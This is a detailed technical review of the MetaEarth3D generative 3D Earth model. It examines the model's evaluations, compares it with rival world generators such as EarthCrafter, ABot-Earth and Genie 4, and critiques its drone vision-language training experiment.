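New York is probably also one of the easier cities for MetaEarth3D. OpenStreetMap's building heights are nearly complete in Brooklyn but almost entirely missing in Dhaka. A good score in Manhattan doesn't show that the model can handle a dense district of small, irregular houses.

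The score means very little for natural landscapes, because a mountain scene presumably doesn't use the wall network. The evidence that such scenes are realistic consists of the height histograms and the paper's example pictures, which the team selected.

Testing other places didn't require a competing model, because FID only needs real images for comparison. Google Earth Studio can produce footage of the Alps or Lagos as easily as of Brooklyn.

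### The experts' ratings

The rating study included a fourth system, InfiniCity, a 2023 city generator that builds scenes from voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels. Fifty experts from fields such as architecture, remote sensing and computer graphics scored renderings from 1 to 5 on perceptual quality, 3D realism, diversity, view consistency and spatial scale. They were not told which system had produced each rendering. MetaEarth3D averaged between 4.1 and 4.9 on all five qualities.

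Average scores from fifty people are fairly precise. If individual scores typically differ from the average by one point, the margin of error is about 0.3 points either way. The choice of which qualities to score and which pictures to show is a bigger concern.

In their earlier studies, Xie and colleagues asked 20 volunteers about picture quality, 3D realism and view consistency. The Beihang team also asked about diversity and about spatial scale, which it built MetaEarth3D to improve. The experts agreed most strongly on spatial scale. They also praised the distinct regional styles, which a system trained on New York could hardly produce. These advantages matter to someone who needs many different cities, but they don't show that any particular street looks more realistic.

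It's also unclear how anyone can judge spatial scale from renderings, since a higher camera shows more ground. The team doesn't explain how it chose the camera heights for this study.

InfiniCity's code isn't public, so Xie and colleagues left it out of their FID comparison. For a comparison by eye, they used pictures that InfiniCity's creators had sent them. The Beihang team says it randomly sampled its renderings from all four systems, but doesn't say how it got InfiniCity's. If it reused published pictures, the experts saw whatever InfiniCity views were available.

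### What agreement with an AI judge shows

The team gave the same rating task to Gemini 3.0 Pro, Google's vision-language model, and reports that its scores closely matched the experts'. Gemini gave the weaker systems lower scores than the experts did, which the team interprets as a sign that Gemini is more sensitive to structural flaws than people are.

*ImagenWorld* (2026), by contrast, compared a model's ratings of generated images with people's and found correlations between 0.57 and 0.70, about as high as those between one person and another. But the model was too lenient about visual defects that people consistently noticed, such as boundary glitches and misaligned layouts. Similar defects are likely in a tiled city with projected walls.

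That result comes from different images, so it doesn't prove that Gemini missed flaws in the Beihang study. But a low score alone doesn't show that Gemini found any, because it may give low scores more readily than a polite expert does. The team could check by adding known faults, such as misaligned windows, to some scenes and seeing whether the scores fall.

*MDMR-Bench* (2026) offers more direct evidence about Gemini. Five people answered yes-or-no questions about generated images, and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the majority in 85.3% of 5,924 decisions. That is a good result, but checking whether a picture meets a stated requirement is simpler than scoring the realism of a 3D city.

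Results can also depend on whether judges give scenes absolute scores or rank them. *MajutsuCity* (2025) compared city generators both ways. On one quality, GaussianCity beat two mesh-based systems in the scores but lost to both in the rankings. According to *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), early studies of AI judges found high agreement with people, but later ones found systematic biases.

In the Beihang study, it was also fairly easy for people and Gemini to agree. There were only four systems, and the team describes InfiniCity's scenes as severely distorted and GaussianCity's roofs as almost without texture, flaws that both a person and a model can detect. Gemini's assessment is also not a second, independent test, because an unrepresentative choice of pictures would skew both results in the same way.

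### Speed, size and "planetary scale"

MetaEarth3D generates 17 square kilometres of city in two hours on an RTX 4090 graphics card, according to the paper. DeepTech深科技 gives the card as the older RTX 3090, which is probably a mistake.

CityDreamer and GaussianCity do their computing frame by frame, while MetaEarth3D first takes two hours to build a mesh, which a game engine can then draw quickly from any angle. Xie and colleagues report that GaussianCity takes 0.093 seconds per frame on an A100, a data-centre card, and CityDreamer takes 5.58 seconds. In two hours, that makes about 77,000 frames for GaussianCity and 1,300 for CityDreamer. GaussianCity therefore looks likely to need less computing time for a short film, but the mesh may well need less for a flight simulator in constant use.

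The largest scene with a stated size is the terrain of about 4,300 square kilometres. The paper doesn't give its resolution, but a square of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels covers 4,295 square kilometres at 16 metres per pixel, and 17 square kilometres at 1 metre per pixel. So the terrain and the city district probably contain the same number of pixels, although the terrain covers 256 times the area.

*MetaEarth3D* claims "spatially consistent generation at the planetary scale". The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, and the terrain covers 0.003% of that. The cost of generating the rest at different levels of detail follows from the stated speed, if the time per pixel stays the same:

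| Task | Time on one card | Time on 2,000 cards |
|---|---|---|
| All land at 1 metre per pixel | about 2,000 years | about 1 year |
| All land at 16 metres per pixel | about 8 years | about 1.5 days |

Dividing the work like this is realistic because the software can generate most tiles without waiting for neighbouring ones. The uncompressed overhead image of all land at 1 metre per pixel would take up about 450 terabytes, which is a lot for a university lab to store but not for a large company.

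None of the published tests checks whether heights, rivers and roads stay consistent over hundreds of kilometres. The Earth's curvature becomes a problem at even shorter distances. The 4,300-square-kilometre terrain is about 65 kilometres across, and on the real Earth the ground at the middle of each side would lie some 84 metres below a flat plane that touches the surface at the centre. A flat grid is still workable for a single region, but a whole planet would need many grids that fit together around a sphere, and the team describes no method for that.

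## Other systems that generate large 3D worlds

The New York test compared MetaEarth3D with two older city generators. MetaEarth3D's closest rivals are two systems from the Chinese company Alibaba that also generate landscapes from overhead views of the Earth. MetaEarth3D's largest continuous scenes are bigger than theirs, but Alibaba's mapping company has put many more places online. Neither MetaEarth3D nor the Alibaba systems show anything moving, which video models such as Google's Genie 4 do well.

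### Systems that learn from complete 3D scenes

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained the networks in *EarthCrafter* on complete 3D scenes, an approach the Beihang team set out to avoid. Most of them work at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, and they presented the system at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They picked sites across the mainland United States from Google Earth's "Things to do" recommendations, captured 45 million images of them, and reconstructed each site in 3D. After removing poor results, they had 50,028 scenes, each 600 metres square, together covering 18,010 square kilometres.

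Reconstructing one scene took about five minutes on an H20, a data-centre graphics card. The final set therefore needed about 174 days on one card, or less than a week on the 32 cards the team used for training. That is a lot of computing for a university lab but not for a large company. The resulting set covers more than twice the area of MetaEarth3D's 1-metre city height maps and has reconstructed roofs and walls instead of building outlines.

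The scenes are less varied than MetaEarth3D's images because they all come from one country, mostly from places worth visiting. Liu and colleagues also discarded very smooth scenes, which tend to come from blurry source images, so plains and flat deserts are probably rare.

EarthCrafter generates shape and colour separately. The shape networks first predict which cubes about 4.5 metres wide contain part of a surface, then refine those into cubes about 56 centimetres wide. The colour network and its decoder then fill each occupied small cube with 16 splats, in this case flat translucent discs. The system doesn't accept text, but users can supply an aerial photograph or an overhead map that labels buildings, roads and woodland. It can also generate a scene without any input.

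To test the shapes, the team compared generated scenes with real ones:

overlap = cubes occupied in both scenes / cubes occupied in either scene

With an image as input, the two-stage method had an overlap of 86.1% for the large cubes, against 82.8% for a single-stage version. For the small cubes, the figures were 25.4% and 18.9%. Small errors can lower this score a lot, because a thin roof that is one small cube too high doesn't overlap with the real one at all. These scores come from the training data, so scores for new places might well be lower.

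EarthCrafter is a chain of five networks with about 3.3 billion parameters in total, so, as in MetaEarth3D, each network has to work with the mistakes of the one before. To prepare the colour networks for such mistakes, Liu and colleagues trained them on shapes whose cubes had been shifted at random by up to one position. This worsened the colour generator's FID from 36.7 to 40.1 when it received a perfect shape and a label map. When it received a generated shape, the results looked more realistic, though Liu's team compared those only by eye. The Beihang team could try the same method with its wall network, which learned from real cities but has to work on generated ones.

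EarthCrafter's main weakness is the small size of its scenes. One run covers a square about 146 metres wide. The software makes larger scenes by generating each new piece to fit the finished ones, and the largest in the paper is about 412 metres wide. (The paper gives these sizes as "146m2" and "412m2", but the cube size shows that they are side lengths.) MetaEarth3D's 17-square-kilometre city covers 100 times the area. The label maps for EarthCrafter's largest scenes also came from sites that overlap the training data, so those scenes don't show how well it extends an unfamiliar place.

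Liu and colleagues report holes and distortions near the tops of tall buildings, façades that are worse than roofs, and poor views from street level. Most of these faults come from the reconstructed training scenes, which the team made from aerial views.

*WorldGrow* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also extends a scene block by block. Li and colleagues cut existing 3D scenes into blocks and adapt a pre-trained generator of 3D objects to fill in a missing block from its surroundings. The system generates a coarse layout before adding detail, which should help keep a large scene coherent. However, they tested it on 3D-FRONT, a collection of furnished rooms, and it may not be able to extend a landscape such as a river valley, where the relevant context can be many kilometres away.

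### ABot-Earth: splats from satellite images

Amap, Alibaba's mapping company, released ABot-Earth 0.5 in June 2026. *ABot-Earth 0.5* (Qian, Ouyang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates Gaussian splats from a satellite image without first making a height map or mesh.

Amap's researchers trained the model on splat reconstructions of real places, which they made from aerial photographs, satellite images and street-level footage and cut into tiles 200 metres wide. They also rendered the tiles from above to imitate satellite photographs, so that they had overhead pictures paired with 3D scenes. Real satellite images contain haze and come from many sensors, so a vision-language model helps adapt each one before generation. The researchers don't report how much difference this makes.

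One run covers a block of 1.6 by 1.6 kilometres and takes about 25 minutes on an A100, or roughly 10 minutes per square kilometre. MetaEarth3D takes about 7 minutes per square kilometre on a consumer card. The software blends overlapping windows within each block, but the published version generates each block independently, so a region larger than one block could have visible seams every 1.6 kilometres. The team aims to make neighbouring blocks match in later versions.

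At launch, ABot-Earth's online map included more than 300 cities in over 190 countries, an average of fewer than two per country. The team estimates that 1,000 A100 cards could generate all of the world's built-up land, about 800,000 square kilometres, in under 10 days. At its stated speed, MetaEarth3D would need about four days for the same area on 1,000 consumer cards, though nobody has tried this.

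*ABot-Earth 0.5* reports an FID of 16.1 for its model, compared with 86.9 for GaussianCity and 69.5 for EarthCrafter. These scores don't show which system is best, because the researchers copied the older ones from papers that, as they note, used different real images and camera positions. Their own "real" images were rendered from splat reconstructions, like the model's training data, which probably makes a low score easier to get. In a more informative comparison with Google Earth, people preferred ABot-Earth's scenes for overall appearance but rated Google Earth higher for geometry and texture.

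Amap released ABot-Earth 0.7 on 10 September 2026. According to 智东西's *从星球到街景一键生成！高德新世界模型来了，消费级显卡可跑* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Amap says the model turns a satellite image or a text prompt into a kilometre-scale city scene in about 10 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and that this is 1,000 times as efficient as traditional methods. Another account of the launch, 财经网's *高德发布新一代ABot-Earth 0.7* (2026), is labelled as company publicity.

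Amap had already claimed the ten-minute figure for version 0.5, as 云飞 (2026) reported in June in *高德发布3D原生城市世界模型ABot-Earth0.5*. The technical report for that version gives speeds only for the A100, which has more memory than most consumer cards, and there seems to be no technical report for 0.7. The figure of 1,000 is also generous, because a thousand times ten minutes is about a week, while Amap says that traditional mapping takes between several hours and several days per square kilometre.

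The clearer change in 0.7 is that the camera can get closer. Amap says the model can generate both whole cities and detailed landmarks, and users of its travel app can fly around some large buildings and tourist sites with an on-screen joystick.

### WorldGen: small scenes for games

Meta's WorldGen turns a prompt such as "cartoon medieval village" into a scene for a game. According to Meta's *Research Update*, WorldGen first arranges rough blocks and works out where a character could walk. It then generates a picture of the whole scene, converts the picture into 3D, splits the result into separate objects, and improves their shapes and textures.

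Meta's WorldGen generates scenes that measure 50 by 50 metres, so about 6,800 of them would fit in MetaEarth3D's city district. According to Meta, systems that build outwards from a single viewpoint start to lose quality 3 to 5 metres away, so 50 metres is an improvement for this kind of tool. Meta wants to make larger scenes and generate them faster. WorldGen is still a research project, and developers can't use it.

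WorldGen has the advantage over MetaEarth3D of splitting the scene into objects, so a game designer could move a barrel or replace a house. In a MetaEarth3D city, the houses belong to one continuous surface, and a parked car is part of the picture on the road. WorldGen also checks that characters can get from one area to another, while MetaEarth3D might put a wall across a road where there should be a bridge.

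### Video world models and memory

A video world model generates what the camera sees, frame by frame, while the user moves around. In simplified form, it learns:

p(next frame | recent frames, user's action)

If the user presses the forward key, the model generates a slightly closer view, and it doesn't need a stored 3D scene to do this. When a house leaves the picture, only the earlier frames, or whatever the model has kept from them, show what it looked like. If the user comes back after that information is lost, the model has to make up the house's appearance again.

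Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, its latest model of this kind, on 27 October 2026. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, list sound, better physics and more natural human movement among its features. Users start with text or an image and can change the scene as they explore. Google began offering it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan on 18 November, according to *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026).

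Genie 4 can keep a scene coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as the public version of Genie 3, according to The Verge as cited in 虎嗅网's Chinese news report *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026). The same report explains that Google's Gemini models help plan events, so that a kitchen fire might lead to smoke and then set off the sprinklers. This should make events follow more sensibly from one another, but it doesn't necessarily help the model remember a building. Google acknowledges that objects and details can still drift over time (Popular AI, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, 2026).

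Two minutes is enough for a short game but not for most drone flights. At 15 metres per second, a drone covers 1.8 kilometres in that time. It would need about four and a half minutes to cross MetaEarth3D's 17-square-kilometre city once, and about three hours to photograph all of it in strips 100 metres apart. The buildings seen from the last strip would need to match those the drone passed on the previous strip.

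Amap reports much longer runs. Its ABot-World Studio, released in July 2026, ran continuously for more than an hour on one RTX 5090 graphics card without crashing or losing picture quality, according to 钟 (2026), in *高德发布通用世界模型工坊ABot-World Studio，5090单卡可小时级生成交互式3D世界*. This figure comes from the company and doesn't show whether the world stays consistent, since a video can stay sharp while the street behind the camera changes completely.

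The same product also generates splat scenes, which users can save and revisit. Gasgoo's *Amap Launches ABot-World Studio, a General World Model Development Platform* (2026) reports that it can export both videos and splats. Offering both makes sense because video provides motion and a stored scene provides permanent memory. But users who need a permanent place still depend on the stored scene, so the product doesn't show that video models have solved the memory problem.

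### Meshes, splats or video?

The systems differ enormously in how much ground a single scene covers:

| System | Output | Largest continuous scene | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaEarth3D (city) | Mesh | 17 km² | 7 minutes per km², RTX 4090 |
| ABot-Earth 0.5 | Splats | 2.56 km² | 10 minutes per km², A100 |
| EarthCrafter | Splats | 0.17 km² | Not reported |
| WorldGen | Mesh | 0.0025 km² | Minutes per scene |
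| Genie 4 | Video | Up to 2 minutes of exploration | Real time |

*MetaEarth3D* makes a good case for generating meshes rather than video. Because a mesh is stable and measurable, it also provides exact heights, distances and surface directions, which can serve as labels for training other models. These labels describe the generated scene, so a tower's height can be labeled accurately even if the tower is in the wrong place.

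The team's case against splats is weaker. Its claim that they are "intrinsically confined to limited spatial volumes" and don't naturally extend to kilometres is too strong, given ABot-Earth's 1.6-kilometre blocks. But splats do need a lot of storage. Amap's researchers give a figure of 100 million splats per block, but their total of 3.2 trillion splats for about 320,000 blocks implies only 10 million. A basic splat needs at least 14 numbers for its position, size, rotation, opacity and colour. At four bytes per number, a block would take up between 0.56 and 5.6 gigabytes before compression. A 1-metre grid of heights and colours for the same area needs about 18 megabytes, plus the wall textures.

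That extra space buys detail. The block has between 4 and 39 splats per square metre of ground, while the height grid has one cell. Splats can form the underside of a tree or the gaps between its branches, neither of which a height grid can represent. They can also change colour with the viewing direction. In EarthCrafter, each splat's red, green and blue values follow a formula of this kind:

brightness = a + b·x + c·y + e·z

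Here x, y and z give the viewing direction, and a, b, c and e are numbers the system generates for each colour. If a is 0.5, b is 0.3 and the others are zero, a window has a brightness of 0.8 from one side and 0.2 from the opposite side, which roughly imitates a reflection. A MetaEarth3D window has the same colour from every direction, so the model's glass and water look painted on.

The two no longer differ clearly in their compatibility with game engines. Splats from ABot-Earth 0.5 can go straight into Unity and Unreal Engine, according to 云飞. But a game engine also has to detect when a drone hits a wall. With a mesh, it can check whether the drone's path crosses a triangle. Splats have soft edges and no definite surface, so developers usually add a simpler mesh for collisions.

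Only video models generate motion themselves. The Beihang team says MetaEarth3D produces static scenes and can't simulate changing weather or seasons. ABot-Earth's training data is also static, because Amap's software removes cars and pedestrians from the reconstructions. Developers can add traffic or rain to a mesh in a game engine, but they have to program it. Genie 4 can generate a crowd from a prompt, though the people in it may change when the camera turns away.

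A mesh is a sensible choice for flights over a whole district because the place has to stay the same for hours. Splats look better for low flights among trees, if the graphics card has enough memory for them. Video suits short exercises in which moving people or vehicles matter more than exact distances.

### Was MetaEarth3D the first?

The Beihang team says MetaEarth3D is the first generative foundation model to achieve "spatially consistent generation at the planetary scale". The group's 2024 model, MetaEarth, already generated satellite images of any size after training on images from around the world, so the claim can only be true if it is limited to 3D scenes, which the quoted wording doesn't mention.

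Liu and colleagues published EarthCrafter in July 2025, nine months before the MetaEarth3D preprint. It generates both cities and natural landscapes in 3D, and they present it as a step towards modelling thousands of square kilometres. Their method for extending scenes also has no fixed limit. EarthCrafter is probably the closest earlier work, but *MetaEarth3D* doesn't cite it. *MetaEarth3D*'s chart of earlier generators gives the impression that nobody had tried 3D generation on a geographic scale.

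EarthCrafter came earlier, but it doesn't disprove the planetary part of the claim if "planetary" refers to worldwide training data. Its training scenes come only from the United States, while MetaEarth3D trained on images from every inhabited continent. EarthCrafter's scenes are also smaller. The largest published one would fit inside a single MetaEarth3D tile at 4 metres per pixel, and MetaEarth3D produced a terrain of about 4,300 square kilometres.

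If it refers to the area generated, MetaEarth3D falls far short too. Goslin's 2025 terrain generator arguably has a better claim based on consistency over long distances, because it uses a coarse elevation map, but it generates only bare terrain.

Amap's researchers similarly describe ABot-Earth 0.5 as the first system to generate interactive, Earth-scale outdoor scenes directly from satellite images, although the MetaEarth3D preprint came out two months earlier. The company also advertised version 0.5 as the world's first "3D-native" city world model in June, then used the same description for version 0.7 in September, as IT之家 reports.

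A narrower claim than "planetary" generation is easier to defend. MetaEarth3D appears to be the first published system to learn from worldwide images and generate textured 3D scenes of both cities and natural terrain, with single scenes covering many square kilometres. That is a substantial advance on EarthCrafter's 412 metres.

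## Training drone vision models on generated scenes

The Beihang team has published one test of MetaEarth3D as a source of training data. The team trained vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, on questions about generated scenes. The models' scores on real drone photographs rose by an average of about 23 percentage points. The team didn't run the comparisons needed to tell how much of the gain came from the 3D scenes and how much from practising the question format.

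### Reading labels off a mesh

An ordinary drone photograph doesn't record how far away anything is. To find out, someone has to survey the site or estimate by eye. In a generated scene, the software knows the position of the camera and of every triangle in the mesh, so it can calculate any distance:

distance = √(horizontal distance² + height difference²)

Suppose a virtual drone hovers 120 metres above a street. On the map, a 40-metre tower stands 90 metres away and a 6-metre house stands 60 metres away. The tower's roof is √(90² + 80²), or about 120 metres, from the camera, and the house's roof is √(60² + 114²), or about 129 metres. The tower's roof is therefore closer, even though the house is closer on the map. A person labelling the picture by eye could easily get this wrong.

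Errors in the generated heights do less harm in training data than in a map. If the height network makes a 10-metre building 40 metres tall, the building also looks 40 metres tall in a slanted view, so the picture matches the label. The two can still conflict in a steep view, where the shadow in the satellite texture might fit a 10-metre building while the label is 40 metres.

The mesh doesn't list separate buildings or cars, so it doesn't directly provide counts of them. A height map makes buildings easier to tell apart, but a person or another model still has to count them.

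### Sixty scenes and 7,690 questions

The team generated 60 scenes for the training set. The natural ones include canyons, volcanoes and snowy mountains, and the built ones include housing, industrial areas, business districts and villages. Software flew a virtual drone along set routes and saved each picture with the camera's position.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then drafted questions and answers for each picture, using the colour image and images of the geometry, such as a height map. People checked the drafts and removed ambiguous questions.

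*MetaEarth3D* describes five kinds of question, and every picture has one of each. The examples below are invented to fit those descriptions:

| Kind | Example question | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Which is closer to the camera, the church or the car park? | The car park |
| Morphology (the shape of the land or buildings) | Does a continuous ridge separate the two valleys? | Yes |
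| Counting | How many buildings stand beside the river? | 7 |
| Geometry | List roofs A, B and C from highest to lowest. | B, A, C |
| Captioning | Describe the terrain and how people use it. | Low houses fill the valley below a steep ridge. |

Most of these answers need only the order of heights or distances. That suits MetaEarth3D because its published description doesn't cover how to recover heights in metres.

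Using GPT-5.2 to write the answers gives up some of the mesh's precision. GPT-5.2 received the heights as an image, so it could have misjudged which of two roofs of similar height was higher, and the human checkers would have had to catch the mistake. For simple comparisons, software could pick two points, compare their stored heights and fill in a standard sentence. The answers would match the mesh exactly, though the wording would be repetitive. The team doesn't report how often its checkers found mistakes.

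The paper's figures for the size of the dataset are also inconsistent. It reports 7,690 questions about 1,838 images, with exactly five questions per image, but 1,838 images would have 9,190 questions. The image count probably has one wrong digit, since 7,690 questions would cover 1,538 images. The checkers could instead have removed 1,500 questions, but then some images would have fewer than five.

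With 1,538 images from 60 scenes, each scene would supply about 26 images and 128 questions. That is a small sample of scenes from a system whose main attraction is an unlimited supply of new places. The team could test whether more variety helps the models learn by spreading the same number of questions over 600 scenes.

### Fine-tuning with small adapters

The team trained existing open models further with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

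new weights = W + (α / r) · B · A

W is a table of the original weights, and A and B are two much narrower tables. The rank r sets how narrow they are, and α sets the strength of the correction. The team used a rank of 16 and an α of 32, so the software doubles the product of B and A before adding it to W. For a table of 2,560 by 2,560 weights, A and B together contain 81,920 numbers, compared with about 6.6 million in W, so training adjusts only 1.25% as many numbers.

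The team trained the models for five passes through the questions. If it used one graphics card and all 7,690 questions, its settings would give about 2,400 updates, a modest amount of training.

The team added these corrections only to the language part of each model. The part that turns a picture into numerical features apparently stayed the same, so the models probably didn't learn to detect new visual details. They probably learned to make better use of features they already had or to give answers in the form the test expects, either of which would raise the score.

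### The gains on real photographs

The test used real drone photographs, some from the team's own flights and some from public websites. The models received only the colour images, without height maps or other 3D data. Testing on real photographs provides much better evidence than testing on more generated scenes would have.

The paper's text names one of the open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B, which has about four billion parameters. Its reference list suggests that the others were InternVL 2.5 and LLaVA-OneVision. It gives these scores for Qwen3-VL-4B:

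| Task | Before | After | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 0.519 | 0.861 | 34.2 | 66% |
| Counting | 0.487 | 0.749 | 26.2 | 54% |

The project page reports an average improvement of "+22.85%" across the five tasks, and DeepTech深科技 repeats the figure. The figure is almost certainly in percentage points, because the paper describes the rise in geometry from 0.519 to 0.861 as "+34%". If it were a relative improvement for Qwen3-VL-4B, scores on the other three tasks would have had to fall slightly on average, but the paper reports improvements in all five.

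*MetaEarth3D* reports that the fine-tuned models also consistently beat the leading closed models, which its text doesn't name. The closed models must be older than the April preprint, and companies have released stronger ones since, so the ranking is out of date. The comparison was also uneven because the open models had been trained on thousands of similar questions and the closed ones had not. Showing the closed models a few sample questions and answers first would have made it fairer.

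The team doesn't give the size of the test set, but it probably had at least 187 counting questions, the fewest that can produce both 0.487 and 0.749 after rounding. This assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that the scores aren't averages of separate groups. With 187 independent questions, the margin of error on the gain would be about 10 points, so a gain of 26 is unlikely to be luck. A lead of a few points over a closed model could still be chance.

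It's also unclear where the correct answers for the real photographs came from. The paper defines a correct answer as one derived from the mesh, but a real photograph has no mesh. If GPT-5.2 drafted the test questions too, their style would closely match that of the training questions.

### Better vision or better test technique?

The paper's formula counts an answer as correct only if it equals the reference answer. If the reference is "7" and an untrained model writes "There appear to be about seven buildings," a strict scoring program would mark that wrong. After training on many answers that contain only a number, the model would write "7" and be marked correct, even if it were no better at counting buildings. The paper doesn't explain whether the team used a more forgiving scoring method or told every model which format to use.

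Models can also learn patterns in the questions themselves. If GPT-5.2 tended to put the correct option first, a fine-tuned model could do well by always choosing the first option. Asking the same questions with the pictures hidden would reveal such shortcuts.

The paper does not report the most useful control, which would be a second copy of Qwen3-VL-4B fine-tuned on the same number of questions in the same format, but about real photographs or scenes from another simulator. If that copy gained 20 points, MetaEarth3D's scenes would add little beyond ordinary practice at answering such questions. A gain of only 5 would mean that the scenes account for most of the improvement.

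Style matters even more for captions, which the team scored with ROUGE-L. This measure finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the model's caption and a reference caption, allowing gaps. It then combines two fractions:

R = shared words / words in the reference

P = shared words / words in the model's caption

score = (1 + β²) · R · P / (R + β² · P)

With β set to 1, R and P count equally. If the nine-word reference is "low houses fill the valley below a steep ridge", the caption "low houses fill the valley below a gentle ridge" shares eight words with it and scores 0.89, although "gentle" is wrong. The caption "a steep ridge rises above a valley full of small houses" is correct but scores 0.30, because it shares only "a steep ridge" in order.

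Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RS-WorldModel*, provide a real example. They fine-tuned a smaller relative of the Beihang team's model, Qwen3-VL-2B, to describe changes between two satellite images. They measured both word overlap and quality as rated by an AI judge:

| Model | ROUGE-L | Judged quality | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, before training | 21.71 | 75.14 | 257 |
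| RS-WorldModel, after training | 26.35 | 86.20 | 207 |
| GPT-5.1 | 14.59 | 91.17 | 817 |

GPT-5.1 had the highest judged quality and the lowest word overlap, probably in part because its answers were about four times as long as RS-WorldModel's. Even the untrained Qwen model beat GPT-5.1 on ROUGE-L. A small model's lead over a closed model on ROUGE-L is therefore very weak evidence that it describes scenes better.

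But fine-tuning also raised the AI judge's quality scores by 11 points, so it changed more than the style. The judge is an imperfect check, because Xu and colleagues also used an AI judge's scores as a reward during training. Still, the Beihang team could easily add a similar rating to its captioning test.

The models probably learned something about height and depth from MetaEarth3D's questions. The largest reported gain was in geometry, where the mesh helps most, and the test used real photographs. But the gain in counting was nearly as large, and the mesh can't supply counts directly. The 22.85 points are best read as the benefit of the whole training set, including its question style and GPT-5.2's answers.

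### AirZoo: training on real places

AirZoo, a dataset from China's National University of Defense Technology and its partners, uses existing 3D maps instead of generated landscapes. It covers 22 countries and contains more than 1.2 million images, according to a Chinese technology news report, 机器之心's *ECCV 2026｜把全球3D地图变成无人机训练场，国防科大AirZoo构建航拍几何3D视觉统一基准* (2026).

Its software loads Google's photorealistic 3D maps into Unreal Engine and flies a simulated drone through them. It saves a colour image, the distance to the surface at every pixel, and the camera's exact position and direction. The researchers planned 95 basic flights and repeated them in conditions such as rain, fog, snow and darkness, for a total of 377 runs.

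The researchers checked the geometry by projecting points from one frame into the next and comparing the distances. The median error was 0.066%, or less than 7 centimetres at a distance of 100 metres. This check shows that the frames are consistent with one another, but it can't detect a building that is in the wrong place on Google's map.

The researchers then fine-tuned existing vision models without changing their designs. 机器之心 reports these results, in which higher scores are better:

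| Model and task | Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaLoc: correct satellite tile ranked first | Real flights | 6.46% | 18.66% |
| MegaLoc: correct tile in the top five | Real flights | 22.16% | 50.53% |
| Depth Anything 3: 3D reconstruction | AirZoo's own test scenes | 54.10 | 86.09 |
| VGGT: 3D reconstruction | UrbanScene3D, a separate benchmark | 43.38 | 52.61 |

These tasks don't involve written answers, so the models couldn't have improved by learning how to phrase them. AirZoo is therefore better evidence that simulated views can improve vision on real flights. The correct tile still came first less than a fifth of the time.

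The gain in 3D reconstruction was 32 points on AirZoo's own scenes but only 9 on the separate benchmark. Those figures come from different models, so the test scenes may not explain the whole difference, though training normally helps most on scenes that resemble the training data.

AirZoo also includes a comparison similar to the control that the Beihang study lacks. The researchers compared their version of RoMa, which finds matching points in two images, with a version trained on a large collection of aerial video. In example pictures, the video-trained version still made local errors that the AirZoo version mostly avoided. Both versions had learned from aerial views, so this is some evidence that the benefit of AirZoo's data goes beyond exposure to such views.

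AirZoo suits tasks that involve real locations. For example, a drone that has lost its satellite positioning signal could compare its view with a satellite map of the same area, and AirZoo provides matching pairs for training. An invented city can't provide these pairs because it has no counterpart on a real map. MetaEarth3D's advantage is that it can supply new places, including regions without detailed 3D maps. Training identical models on equal numbers of images from each system, then testing them on the same real flights, could show whether that advantage matters. AirZoo's images and rendering software are public, which would make the experiment easier.

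DeepTech深科技 suggests that generated scenes could also provide "black swan" cases, or rare events with serious consequences. The Beihang team's list of scene types doesn't include floods, fires or collapsed buildings. Such events are also scarce in ordinary satellite images, so MetaEarth3D may have learned too little about them to generate them well.

### One moment, in visible light

MetaEarth3D's scenes are static, so a drone model trained on them might learn to recognise a village by its green trees and then recognise it less reliably in winter.

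Developers can add fog, rain or darkness in a game engine, as AirZoo did, but changing the season is harder because the satellite picture already includes the trees' leaves and shadows. Bare winter trees also expose ground that the summer picture doesn't show.

Cars in the generated scenes are part of the road texture and don't move. A drone vision model can learn to recognise them from above but can't learn to follow them through traffic. Developers who add moving 3D cars would also need to remove the ones in the texture.

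One way to learn changes over time is to train on satellite images of the same places from different dates, as Xu and colleagues did with RS-WorldModel. The model takes a current image, a written description of a change, and details such as the new date and sun angle, then generates a later view. The researchers kept images with up to 90% cloud cover so that the model could learn to generate cloudy scenes, whereas the Beihang team removed cloudy images. RS-WorldModel's output is a flat picture of 256 by 256 pixels, so it can't replace a 3D scene.

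Drones also carry sensors such as thermal cameras, which measure heat, so a car with a warm engine can stand out even at night. MetaEarth3D's textures contain colours but no temperatures, so two identical cars would look the same whether or not their engines were running.

Lidar is easier to imitate because it measures distance with laser pulses, and software can trace each pulse to the mesh and calculate how far it travels. The result would be too simple around trees, where real pulses pass between leaves and reach the ground. Realistic signal strengths would also require information about materials. DeepTech says future versions could add materials and other physical properties to the objects in a scene.

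### MetaEarth-MM and the planned MetaEarth-XD

The team has proposed a successor, MetaEarth-XD, that would add changes over time and infrared, radar and hyperspectral images, which record light in many narrow bands. So far it exists only as an outline in the MetaEarth3D paper, with no detailed design or release date.

Five of MetaEarth3D's six authors have already helped build a model that covers some of these image types in 2D. *MetaEarth-MM* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles five kinds of overhead image: colour, near-infrared, radar, panchromatic (a single band covering a wide range of light) and OpenStreetMap maps. The team trained it on 2.8 million images with ground resolutions from 0.5 to 10 metres per pixel.

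Older systems often need a separate network for each translation, such as radar to colour. Five image types allow 20 such translations. MetaEarth-MM instead estimates a shared description of the place, s, and generates each image from it:

p(image A, image B | s) = p(image A | s) · p(image B | s)

Under this formula, once the model knows what is at a location, neither image gives any further information about the other. That is a simplification, since a colour photograph and a radar image taken on the same day might both show the same ship. But it lets the system use what it learns from one pair of image types when it generates another.

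The model uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. During training, the software mixes each compressed image with noise:

mixture = (1 − t) · image + t · noise

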